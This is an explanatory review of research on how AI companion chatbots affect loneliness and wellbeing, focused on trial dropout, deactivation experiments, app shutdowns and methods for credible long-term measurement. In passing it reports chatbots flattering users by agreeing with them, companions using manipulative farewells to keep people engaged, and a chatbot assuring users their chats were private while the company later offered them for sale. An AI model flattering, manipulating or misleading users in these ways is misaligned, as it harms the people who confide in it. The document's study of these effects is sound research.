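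Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested agreement instead of warmth. For three weeks, Americans discussed personal decisions with a chatbot that took their side, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, while a fourth group had no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. This comparison doesn't show that either group was less satisfied than people without a chatbot.

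### How many people the trials lost

| Trial | Length | Started | Finished | How the main analysis treated missing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,539 | 981 (39%) | Left them out |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 183 | 155 (85%) | Left them out |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,400 | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without | Used a likelihood method that assumes missing at random |
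| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 1,820 (90%) | Used the ratings they gave before leaving, with weighting as a check |

The OpenAI and MIT trial lost far more participants than the other trials, partly because of its rules. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row within a week, sent fewer than ten messages a session on average, or failed to complete a weekly survey within 72 hours of its issue. These rules could turn leavers into non-respondents, in the terms used earlier, because someone who lost interest in ChatGPT could be excluded from the results even if they were willing to answer every survey.

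The researchers also excluded people who did not keep to their assigned mode. Voice users could break this rule by typing, but text users could hardly break it because the researchers had switched off voice for them. A woman in a voice group who typed because she didn't want her family to overhear could be excluded, while a woman with the same worry in the text group would stay in. The rule could therefore leave different kinds of people in the two groups even if both lost the same number.

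With 61% of participants missing, the results from those who finished reveal little about everyone who enrolled. Suppose the finishers in two conditions were equally lonely, but the missing members of one condition were half a point lonelier than those of the other on the trial's scale from 1 to 4. The true difference between the conditions would be about 0.3 points, but the finishers' results would not show it.

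Guingrich and Graziano lost fewer people, and the losses were fairly even. In the Replika group, 12 of 90 people dropped out, compared with 16 of 93 in the word-game group. As they had planned in advance, the researchers analysed only the 155 who finished. But 16 of the 28 dropouts had answered at least the day 7 survey, and a mixed model could have used those answers. The trial's size is probably a bigger limitation. With groups of 78 and 77, it had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

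Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition between conditions (χ² = 2.05, P = .36). Those values fit a test of three groups, not four, so the test probably compared only the three chatbot groups and left out the group without a chatbot. If the four groups were about the same size, a gap as wide as 15.7% versus 10% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because people with a chatbot had to complete all 12 sessions to count as finishers, while people without one had to answer only two surveys. Someone who missed one session but answered the final survey would count as lost from a chatbot group.

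This matters little for the main result, which compares two chatbot groups with the same schedule. If 16% of each group were missing, the missing users of the agreeable chatbot would need to be about 1 point more satisfied with their social lives than the missing users of the neutral one to cancel the difference of 0.19. A gap that large, roughly one standard deviation, would be surprising.

The human texters in the UBC trial came in pairs, so if one student stopped replying, the partner lost the treatment too and may have felt rejected. If ignored students tended to skip the final survey, the results would make texting a peer look more helpful than it was. Sam never stopped replying, so the chatbot group could not lose people in this way. UBC's account gives no count of the students lost from each group.

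### Cochrane's questions about missing outcomes

Cochrane's tool for judging randomised trials deals with missing outcomes through four questions, which reviewers apply to one result at a time.

1. Did the researchers have the outcome for all, or nearly all, of the people they randomised?
2. If not, is there evidence that the missing outcomes did not bias the result?
3. If there is no such evidence, could a person's chance of going missing depend on their true outcome?
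4. If it could, is it likely that it did?

A "yes" to either of the first two questions, or a "no" to the third, means a low risk of bias. If reviewers reach the fourth question, a "no" leaves some concerns and a "yes" means a high risk.

The trial by Fang and colleagues had final emotional dependence scores for 39% of the people who enrolled, so the answer to the first question is no. The main models use only the finishers and adjust for their age, gender, daily use and starting score, but this doesn't show that the missing people fared like the finishers. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so anyone who left during that week has no starting score either. Whether a score is missing could clearly depend on how dependent the person was, and here it very probably did. The rules excluded people who went three days without opening the chatbot, and such people are unlikely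 to be dependent on it. The result is therefore at high risk of bias. The finishers' average probably overstates dependence among everyone who enrolled, though it is less clear how the exclusions affected the differences between conditions.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation (91.2%) reached the final session. Kirk and colleagues found no differential attrition between the versions, and their results held up when they weighted the data. Neither check rules out bias from unrecorded causes, but the small number of missing people limits how large that bias can be. If warmth had lowered average emotional health by 0.1 standard deviations but the finishers showed no difference, the missing users of warm versions would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations worse off than the missing users of cold ones. A gap that large is implausible,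 so the risk of bias in the result for average emotional health is low.

The same reasoning shows that dropout alone cannot explain the finding on attachment. Sadness at parting rose by 1.92 points a week, or nearly 6 points between the first rating and the last. For dropout alone to produce that rise, the 9% who left would need to have scored about 65 points lower than those who stayed, which is impossible because the average score was below 50. A better reason for caution is that most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

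Dropout matters more when the outcome is a rare crisis. Participants had a button for reporting harm and ending a conversation, and they pressed it only for technical problems. But 176 people started the conversations and did not finish. If three of them left because the chatbot had badly distressed them, the averages would hardly change, yet the trial would have missed the outcome that most worries regulators.

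### Paying people to keep talking

Trials keep people partly by paying them. Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 for completing the study, had participants upload screenshots of each day's session, and warned those who fell short that they might have to leave. Their participants chatted or played on 6.6 days a week. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. Fang and colleagues offered $100 and still lost most of their participants. But the money was for completing the whole study, so people who had already broken the rules had little reason to continue.

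Most participants stop using a companion once they are no longer paid to. Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued. Only 14 of the 65 who replied from the Replika group had used it again, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Six people (9%) were still using Replika, which is within the range of the rough industry figures for companion apps after a month. The UBC students could keep using their chat rooms for an extra week, and Metko reports that those paired with a person continued at more than twice the rate of those paired with Sam.

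So a trial can have low attrition because it pays for use that few participants would have chosen. Suppose 100 people receive a companion, and 80 of them have no real interest in it. In ordinary life, those 80 delete it within days and are unaffected, while the other 20 talk to it for two hours a night and lose 4 points of wellbeing. The average effect is −0.8. In a paid trial, all 100 chat for ten minutes a day. The 80 gain half a point from a daily pause to reflect, and the 20, who now have a fixed routine, lose half a point. The average effect is +0.3. Nobody dropped out, and the trial correctly measured the effect of paid daily use, but a regulator would want to know the effect of the app as people ordinarily use it.

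The real trials resemble this example in some respects. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 71.5% of the participants who finished had never used a companion chatbot. Participants could talk for longer than the required five minutes a day, but they averaged 5.32 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. So the trial has no data on people who talk to a companion all evening. Experiments that ask existing users to give up AI at least start with people who chose to use it.

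Researchers can keep attrition low by paying people to answer surveys whether or not they use the product, but most of these trials let people take part only if they used it.

The trials also last only two to four weeks. That may be long enough to detect a change in mood, but a person who gradually stops seeing friends might not notice the loss for months. When Kirk and colleagues ended their trial, the warm versions were still losing their appeal and sadness at parting was still rising, so nobody knows where either would have levelled off.

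### Isolating the effect of a design feature

Researchers who run these trials can reasonably reply that they often want to know what a particular feature does, and that artificial conditions help them find out. Kirk and colleagues gave every group the same pay and schedule, and assigned topics and memory independently of warmth. If users of the warm versions became more attached, warmth is the likely cause. In ordinary life, people who prefer warm chatbots would choose them, and nobody could separate the effect of warmth from the effect of being the kind of person who prefers it. Ibrahim and colleagues' result is useful to a company for the same reason, since the company can make its chatbot less agreeable without first settling whether chatbots are good for people overall.

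The reply holds for what a feature does within a fixed amount of use. But features can also change how much people use a product, and a fixed schedule suppresses that effect. Even with fixed schedules, these trials show signs of it. People assigned to the engaging voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those assigned to text. Participants who had talked to warm versions scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale of inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

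Suppose an hour with a warm companion lowers a person's wellbeing by the same small amount as an hour with a cold one, but people spend twice as many hours with the warm one when they can choose. A trial that fixes everyone's hours would correctly find no difference between the two, but the warm companion would do twice the harm outside the trial.

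## What happens when users are made to stop?

Most people in the trials above had never chosen to use a companion. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead recruit people who already use a product and randomly assign some of them to give it up for a time, which removes each person's usual amount of use.

Assigning people to quit at random also keeps how they were doing from affecting who quits. Suppose 100 people use a companion that has no effect on them. Half are having a good month and score 60 on a wellbeing scale, and half are having a bad month and score 40. If they choose for themselves, 30 of those having a good month quit, and 10 of those having a bad month do. The quitters average 55 and those who stay average 46.7, so quitting seems to raise wellbeing by about 8 points. If a coin toss decides who quits, both groups average about 50.

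An outside event, such as a company closing an app, can also make people stop regardless of how they were doing. But researchers then need a comparison group that the event didn't affect. In either case, people can still drop out of the surveys.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Economists have used the method on social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, while a control group deactivated for 24 hours. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety all improved slightly in the four-week group, but loneliness barely changed (an improvement of 0.03 standard deviations, P = .54).

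Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran two much larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Participants who logged back in lost the payment, but the researchers kept them in the study and still asked them to complete the surveys.

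| Product and year of the experiment | Time without it, treatment and control | Main effect (standard deviations) | Missing from the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks and 1 day | Wellbeing +0.09 | 1% |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks and 1 week | Emotional state +0.060 | 10% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks and 1 week | Emotional state +0.041 | 13% |
| AI assistants, 2026 | 14 days and 1 day | Loneliness −0.10 | 20% |

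The effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested.

Allcott and colleagues had the control group take a short break too, so that everyone would have the same experience of joining a deactivation study. Otherwise, only the treatment group would have deactivated, and its members might have answered differently because they had guessed what the study was about. The researchers also hoped that the short break would keep the two groups' dropout rates close together. Because both groups stopped, the experiment measures the effect of the treatment group's extra weeks, not of its whole break.

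Allcott and colleagues also used the 2020 data to test the kinds of evidence that most companion research relies on. They estimated the effect of Facebook and Instagram again without using the random assignment, first by comparing heavier with lighter users and then by following the same people over time. Both methods gave results that differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This evidence comes from social media, but people who choose to talk to a companion, and to keep talking to it, probably differ from other people at least as much as heavy Facebook users do.

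The results also depend on what people do instead. Participants who deactivated Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved in other phone apps, and those who deactivated Instagram spent all of it there. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, rather than with time spent with friends. If people who gave up Replika moved their conversations to ChatGPT, a deactivation experiment would compare one companion with another.

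### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied the method to AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. Few used ChatGPT mainly as a companion, since 84.7% named productivity as their most frequent use.

Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. It could not detect use of other assistants' phone apps, so the researchers relied on participants to report that themselves. Of those who reached the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the controls had kept to their assigned break.

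At the end of the two weeks, people in the 14-day group were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the controls (P = .03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some wrote that they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces human contact even when people don't use it for company, because asking for help is often how a conversation starts.

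Emotional state did not change significantly. This is nearly the reverse of the 2018 Facebook result, where mood improved and loneliness stayed the same. The difference may be real, since Facebook connects people with each other and ChatGPT doesn't. But each experiment measured many outcomes, and effects this small can easily be significant for one outcome and not for another.

Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations (P = .02). This may be because those who had stopped for 14 days went on using AI less than before, rather than because the break itself had a lasting effect. They also reported feeling more competent and autonomous than the controls, a difference that had not been significant when the break ended.

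There are two other reasons for caution. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made their estimates more precise, but when a study has too few participants to reliably detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who had just gone two weeks without AI may have looked for signs that it did them good.

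The result is at most suggestive for companions. A companion is a more direct substitute for friends than a recipe assistant is, so giving it up might reduce loneliness more. But someone who turned to a companion because he had nobody else can't go back to asking his colleagues, so the same two weeks could be much lonelier for him.

### Who would stop for $40 a week?

To enter the study, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They also had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and use Chrome as their main browser. Of 7,900 people screened, 1,250 met all the conditions and 625 took part.

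The payment rule applied before random assignment, so it doesn't make the two groups differ, but it does change whom the result describes. Someone who would refuse $40, or any sum, probably needs AI for work or feels unable to do without it. In a similar study of companions, the rule would remove many of the most attached users, including those a companion is helping most and those most dependent on it. Losing them could make the average effect of stopping look better or worse than it would be for all users.

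The social media experiments also included only people who were willing to stop. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million people. Of these, 673,388 clicked on it, and 43,249 agreed to deactivate for $25 a week, consented and completed the enrolment survey. Allcott and colleagues weighted their sample to resemble ordinary users in traits such as education and politics, but they warn that their participants may also differ in unrecorded ways.

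Like the surveys of current users, a deactivation experiment leaves out everyone who had already quit, so it estimates only how stopping affects people who were still using the product.

### More controls disappeared

In the AI experiment, 263 of the 306 people in the 14-day group (85.9%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 of the 319 controls (74.3%). That difference of 11.7 percentage points is large enough to matter for an effect this small.

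Money probably explains much of it. Everyone could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but the 14-day group could earn another $80 for staying off AI, while the controls could earn only $5.71 for their single day. After that day, the controls had little left to earn. Although their short break had made both groups feel part of the same study, staying in it was less worthwhile for the controls.

Tromholt's 2016 Facebook experiment had almost the same pattern. It asked a treatment group of Danes to stay off Facebook for a week. According to Allcott and colleagues, it lost 12% of that group and 26% of the controls. But in the 2020 experiments, the deactivation groups were only about two percentage points more likely to finish than the controls.

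Zhao and colleagues handled missing answers in their main analysis with full-information maximum likelihood, so someone who dropped out after the first week still contributed that week's answers. They also used inverse probability weighting to adjust for unequal dropout, and got estimates of similar size and direction. Both methods assume that the outcomes are missing at random. The midway surveys make this more plausible than a single survey at the start would, but neither method can correct for people who left because of something that happened after their last answer.

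### How much could the missing controls matter?

Lee bounds give an idea of the possible error without that assumption. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Zhao and colleagues. The share to trim from the 14-day group is

(0.859 − 0.743) / 0.859 = 13.6%, or about 36 of the 263 people.

These 36 represent the people who answered only because they were in the 14-day group, perhaps to protect their $80. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the highest or lowest 13.6% moves the average of the rest by φ(1.10) / 0.864, or about 0.25 standard deviations.

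- If the 36 were the loneliest people in the group, the effect for the others would be −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35.
- If they were the least lonely, it would be −0.10 + 0.25 = +0.15.

For people who would have answered in either group, two weeks without AI might have reduced loneliness by as much as a third of a standard deviation or increased it slightly. This range is rough because it adds a shift in raw scores to an estimate from a statistical model, and it doesn't include chance error. The same calculation for the follow-up, which 233 people in the 14-day group and 209 controls answered, gives about −0.42 to +0.10 standard deviations.

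Small gaps in dropout between groups can matter when effects are small. In the 2020 experiments, dropout differed by two percentage points, so calculating Lee bounds meant trimming about 2% of the deactivation group. Removing the top or bottom 2% of a bell curve moves the average by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is nearly the whole Facebook effect. The bounds Allcott and colleagues report for the effect on emotional state excluded zero for Facebook but not for Instagram.

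Trimming within groups of people who were similarly lonely at the start would narrow the range, because the 36 could then only be people who ended up less lonely than their starting scores predicted, rather than the least lonely people overall. If the first and last scores had a correlation of 0.8, the spread among people with the same starting score would be √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the original. Trimming the same share at every level would then move the average by 0.15 instead of 0.25, giving bounds of −0.25 to +0.05. The bounds would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.92, which is very high for a questionnaire answered three weeks apart.

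Lee's assumption that assignment affects response in only one direction may also fail here. Some people may have resumed use after four days, lost the bonus and ignored the remaining surveys, but would have completed them in the control group. If there were many such people, even the range from −0.35 to +0.15 could be too narrow.

On the other hand, the extremes are unlikely, because they require the 36 people to be at one end of the scale. A delta adjustment is more realistic. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the controls are missing. If the missing people in both groups were less lonely than their records predict by the same amount, that amount would have to be 0.86 standard deviations to cancel the effect, which would be surprising. If only the missing controls were less lonely than predicted, perhaps because they were out with friends and had no time for surveys, 0.39 would be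 enough, which is easier to believe. Two weeks without AI probably reduced loneliness a little in this group, but the unequal losses leave real doubt.

### When the company decides

Companies have sometimes shut down or changed companions for all their users at once. This affects people who would never have accepted $40 to stop using them, including the most attached users.

When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, collected users' accounts of the loss. Some grieved as they would for a person they loved, others were hardly affected, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another platform. These people chose to come forward, and no record existed of how all users had been doing before the closure, so their accounts can't show how common each reaction was.

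Researchers have more data on Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023. The company made the change worldwide after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now suggested changing the subject. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit forums that January and February. Daily negative posts rose from 23 before the change to 141 after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%).

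The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts at the same time in 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the removal very probably caused the outcry. The number of users it harmed is less clear. The percentages describe posts, not people, and daily posts quadrupled. Some of the rise may have come from users who first posted to complain. As in the Reddit study by Yuan and colleagues, users who stopped posting would not appear in the data. De Freitas and colleagues say this part of their work cannot establish causation. Their data also end in February, which is too early to show who recovered after Replika offered longer-standing users their old companions back on March 24.

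To test cause and effect, researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale, those who imagined that their companion had turned cold expected to mourn at a level of 51, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The figure was 39 when the imagined company also let users return to the old version. In another survey, 120 Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion (64) more than losing a favourite app or car, but less than losing a pet (75). That survey recruited through Replika's official forum and chat server, where people who had left without regret were unlikely to see it. Both studies measured what people expected to feel, which may differ from what they would feel a month after a real loss.

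Replika's users could also keep talking to their companions throughout the episode, and many of the people in the data never stopped. The episode shows what happens when a companion changes, rather than when users are made to stop.

Character.AI's limits on minors come closer to a natural experiment. In November 2025 the company ended open-ended chats for users under 18, after limiting their daily hours. Because age rather than mood decided who lost access, researchers could compare users slightly under 18 with users slightly over. But teenagers who gave a false age might keep their access, and the most attached have the most reason to do so. Others could move to a different app. Researchers would also have to measure wellbeing outside Character.AI, because a survey inside the chats would miss everyone the rule had removed.

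### Why grief is not the effect of use in reverse

Distress after a shutdown does not prove that the companion had been doing people good. The effect of using a companion is the difference between a person's life with it and the life she would have had if she had never started. To measure the effect of losing it, we would have to compare her life after the loss with the life she would have had if the companion had continued. A person who never had a companion has nothing to grieve for, so the two effects can differ in size and even in direction.

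Suppose a woman's wellbeing is 6 out of 10 before she starts using an AI companion. After a year it is 5.5, because she sees less of her friends. The app closes, and her wellbeing drops to 4 for a month, then returns to 6 as she starts seeing her friends again. Comparing the month before the closure with the month after would suggest that the companion had raised her wellbeing by 1.5 points, when it had lowered it by half a point. Another woman might also fall to 4 after losing a companion that had raised her wellbeing from 6 to 7. The fall alone therefore doesn't show whether a companion helped or harmed its user.

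The first woman's grief still counts as harm, because she would have avoided it by never starting. Anyone deciding whether to use a companion should consider the chance that the company will withdraw it. Under the treatment policy strategy, her month at 4 is part of the effect of having received the product, if researchers are still surveying her then.

Deactivation experiments avoid much of this grief because participants agree to the break, are paid for it and know when it will end. That makes them a better guide than shutdowns to the effect of ordinary use, but a two-week break can still mislead. Participants may miss their companion before they have had time to rebuild a friendship, which would make stopping look worse than it eventually proves to be. The experiment could also make stopping look too good if the novelty of a break lifts people's mood for those two weeks and then wears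 off.

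## How could researchers and AI companies measure long-term effects credibly?

None of the companion studies described so far enrolled people as they started using a product, followed them for a year whether or not they kept using it, and compared them with a randomised control group. Each of these steps is feasible, but some need a company's cooperation.

### Starting at sign-up

An inception cohort is a group of people whom researchers enrol when they start using a product and keep following even if they stop using it. For a companion app, the company would invite a random sample of new account holders, and those who agreed would answer a short survey before their first conversation. Surveying people that early avoids the prevalent-user bias that affects surveys of current users.

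Many people will ignore the invitation to join the study. The company can check how much this matters by comparing how long they and the participants keep using the app, using only group totals and no names. If 10% of participants are still active after a month, but only 3% of those who ignored the invitation are, the study has too many committed users, and the analyst should give more weight to participants who stopped using the app early.

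General assistants are harder to study this way, because someone may open a ChatGPT account for homework and start confiding in it a year later. Researchers could enrol all kinds of new users and ask them each month whether they have started using the assistant for company or support. The last survey before a person says yes would be their baseline. Researchers could use Folk and Dunn's four surveys similarly, but these were four months apart, so anyone who started and stopped between two surveys was not surveyed during that period of use.

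A cohort shows how people change but not why. Suppose people who normally score 5 on a wellbeing scale tend to sign up in a bad month, when they score 4, and are back at 5 a year later whether or not they use a companion. The cohort would show a 1-point gain that the companion did not cause. Researchers therefore also need a randomised comparison, which companies can supply.

### Staying in touch with people who leave

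When people join the study, researchers should ask for separate permission to send surveys, receive usage totals, look up health records, and keep in touch after the person deletes the account. The research team should hold the contact details itself. If only the company holds them, it may have to erase them when a person deletes her account, and she may then drop out of the study. If the team has its own copy, she can stay in the study after deleting her account, and a link in every survey lets her leave.

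Researchers should send all participants the same surveys on the same schedule, for example one week, one month, three months, six months and a year after they sign up. Zhang and colleagues could reach people who had quit Character.AI because they sent their survey outside the app, but they lost touch with anyone who left Prolific. They would probably have lost fewer people if they had collected email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Some long-running studies also ask each participant to name a friend or relative who will know where they have moved. A study of AI companions could do this too, if its letters to the friend or relative never mention chatbots.

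In *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2009) pooled hundreds of trials of ways to get more people to answer surveys. The table converts some of their results for postal surveys into response rates.

| Change to the survey | Odds ratio for answering | Response rate if it would otherwise be 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people | 1.87 | 55% |
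| Using a shorter questionnaire | 1.64 | 52% |
| Sending the payment with the questionnaire instead of afterwards | 1.61 | 52% |
| Telling people in advance that it is coming | 1.45 | 49% |
| Contacting them again if they don't answer | 1.35 | 47% |
| Having a university as sponsor | 1.32 | 47% |

The results varied considerably between trials, and the gains can't simply be added together. Shorter questionnaires also helped online, with an odds ratio of 1.73. The evidence for apps is weaker because it compares whole trials, but Jabir and colleagues cite an earlier review in which trials of smartphone programmes lost fewer people if they paid participants and sent reminders.

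A study of AI companions should pay participants only for answering questions, and pay them all the same amount, including the control group and people who stop using the companion. Unequal pay probably explains why a larger share of the control group dropped out of the experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI.

A higher response rate doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. In the Norwegian survey that Dutz and colleagues analysed, higher payments brought in more people but increased the bias. Researchers need to learn about the people who don't respond to ordinary reminders and payments.

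### Pursuing a random sample of non-respondents

In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, published a method for handling survey nonresponse. They proposed mailing a questionnaire to everyone and then sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Interviews cost far more than letters, so they couldn't afford to visit everyone.

Suppose 10,000 people join a companion study when they sign up. A year later, 4,000 answer the survey, and their wellbeing has risen by 2 points on average. The researchers choose 300 of the other 6,000 at random and pursue them with phone calls, letters and a larger payment. Of these, 240 respond, and their wellbeing has fallen by 1.5 points on average. The estimate for all 10,000 is

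0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.1.

Each of the 240 represents 25 people. An analyst who weighted all 4,240 answers equally would get an average of +1.8, because the 240 provide only 6% of the answers but represent 60% of the cohort. Staff must also choose the 300 at random. If they called the people who seemed most likely to pick up, the 240 would represent only non-respondents who are easy to reach.

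The ordinary survey missed 60% of the cohort, or 6,000 people. The follow-up reached 240 of the 300 nonrespondents it pursued, and those 240 can represent 4,800 of the 6,000. That leaves 1,200 people, or 12% of the cohort, unaccounted for. The estimate of −0.1 assumes that these people resemble the 240. If their average change is m, the average for the whole cohort is 0.08 + 0.12m, which is about −0.4 if they lost 4 points each and +0.3 if they gained 2. If changes can range from −10 to +10, the follow-up narrows the worst-case bounds from between −5.2 and +6.8 to between −1.1 and +1.3, before allowing for chance.

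The method is somewhat less precise. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval from the ordinary survey runs from about 1.85 to 2.15, but it is centered on the wrong value. The interval from the two phases together runs from about −0.5 to +0.3. This result would show that only the people who answered readily had the average gain of 2 points, but it wouldn't show that the companion harms people.

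People may also answer differently by phone than online, often more cheerfully. To check, the researchers could phone a random 200 of the 4,000 people who would otherwise have answered online. If those 200 score half a point higher than the rest, the pursued group's true average is probably nearer −2.0 than −1.5, and the cohort estimate becomes −0.4.

Researchers can use the company's usage records to focus their follow-up on the people they worry about most. For example, they might try to contact one in five of the heavy users who suddenly stopped and one in forty of those who opened the app only twice. Sampling the groups at different rates adds no bias as long as researchers know each person's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly.

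### Health and death records

Even a good survey will record few of the rarest and most serious harms. If 2 in 1,000 people have a serious crisis in a year, a study of 1,000 people will include about two cases. Suppose a companion doubled that rate. In a year-long trial with 10,000 people in each group, about 40 companion users would have a crisis, compared with about 20 people in the control group, and the trial would have roughly a 73% chance of detecting the difference. Surveying 20,000 people is expensive, and people in crisis may not respond.

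Official records can fill part of this gap for people who consent when they join. In the United States, approved researchers can check names against the National Death Index, which compiles death records from the states. In countries with national health systems, researchers can often link a person's hospital admissions and prescriptions too. European law treats health data as a special category that needs stronger legal grounds than ordinary data, so researchers should arrange consent at the start, when they can still reach everyone.

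Records include people who leave or don't answer surveys, but they show only the care that people received. A man who has stopped seeing his friends and never visits a doctor looks healthy in them. They may also mislead in the other direction, since someone whose AI companion persuaded her to see a therapist could appear to have become ill after signing up. Records are best for measuring deaths and emergencies, and surveys for loneliness and wellbeing.

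### What only companies can do

A company decides who gets each feature and when, so it can randomise at a scale that outside researchers can't match. If it wants to know the effect of the whole product, it can hold a lottery. Suppose 10,000 people would like a paid companion that most of them can't afford, and the company gives free subscriptions to a random half. A year later, 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers have used it, and the winners' wellbeing is 0.2 points lower on average. That is the effect of being offered the subscription. Dividing it by the difference in use gives

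−0.2 / (0.60 − 0.20) = −0.5 points

for each person who used the companion because of the lottery. This second figure requires two assumptions: that winning affected people only through the companion, and that it put nobody off using one. Neither figure is reliable unless the company also measures the outcomes of winners who quit.

To measure the effects of a particular feature, a company can keep a long-term holdout, a small random group of users who go without the feature for months or years after everyone else receives it. Technology companies already do this to learn how changes affect their business. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes long-running experiments at Google that measured how people learn to ignore ads. Google then halved the number of ads in its mobile search results. The same method could measure how a companion's memory or its way of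 saying goodbye affects users over a year.

Companies that already run holdouts usually measure what happens inside the product, which isn't enough. Suppose a company gives a memory feature to 10,000 new users and withholds it from another 10,000.

| After a year | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the app | 4,000, up 2 points on average | 2,000, up 1 point |
| Left | 6,000, down 2 points | 8,000, no change |
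| Average in a survey inside the app | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Average for everyone assigned | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The feature lowered wellbeing by 0.6 points, but a survey inside the app would show a 1-point benefit, and the retention figures would make the feature look even better. Researchers would detect the harm only if they sent a survey outside the app to everyone in both groups, including people who had stopped using the app.

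### Withholding support, and contacting people who left

A lonely person in a control group may go without something that would have helped. But while the evidence is mixed on whether companions help, researchers can't say which group is worse off. A lottery for extra subscriptions takes nothing from anyone, and every participant should get information about human support. Taking a companion away from people who are already attached to it is much harder to justify, because it can cause grief, as Replika's changes did. Researchers should therefore randomise new users or new features where they can, and use deactivation experiments only with people who agree to a break.

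A control group should also never lack protections that people already have reason to trust. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, forbids operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for responding to suicidal users. A company there can't lawfully withhold such a protocol from a control group, though it could compare two versions of one. An independent committee should monitor the results as they arrive and have the authority to stop the experiment.

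Companies test features on their users all the time without asking. In 2014, Facebook published an experiment in which it had altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds, and many people were angry that the users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part. Changing how an AI companion talks to someone who confides in it is more intimate than changing a news feed. A company should ask permission before such an experiment, even though some users will refuse and the results will cover only those who accept.

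People who delete a companion may want nothing more to do with it. Researchers need their permission in advance to contact them, a limit on the number of attempts, and a way for them to opt out permanently. The message should come from the research team. A message in the companion's voice, or with a link back to the app, would work much like the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, and might bring someone back to a product they had struggled to give up. Two-phase follow-up is gentler in that researchers press 300 people instead of 6,000.

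Minors are harder to study. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, so a study of adults alone would omit many users. But if teenagers need a parent's permission to join, the study will miss those who hide their use from their parents. Ethics committees can sometimes waive that requirement when the risk is low, but a study that tracks self-harm may not qualify. Teenagers who lied about their age will end up in the adult cohort.

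### Protecting intimate conversations

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to users' data after they have left. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its data up for sale. State attorneys general say it includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The opening bid was $10 million. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it told them that nothing would be shared without their permission, according to a US Justice Department filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. North Carolina's attorney general says the court has ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat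 Logs Sale* (2026).

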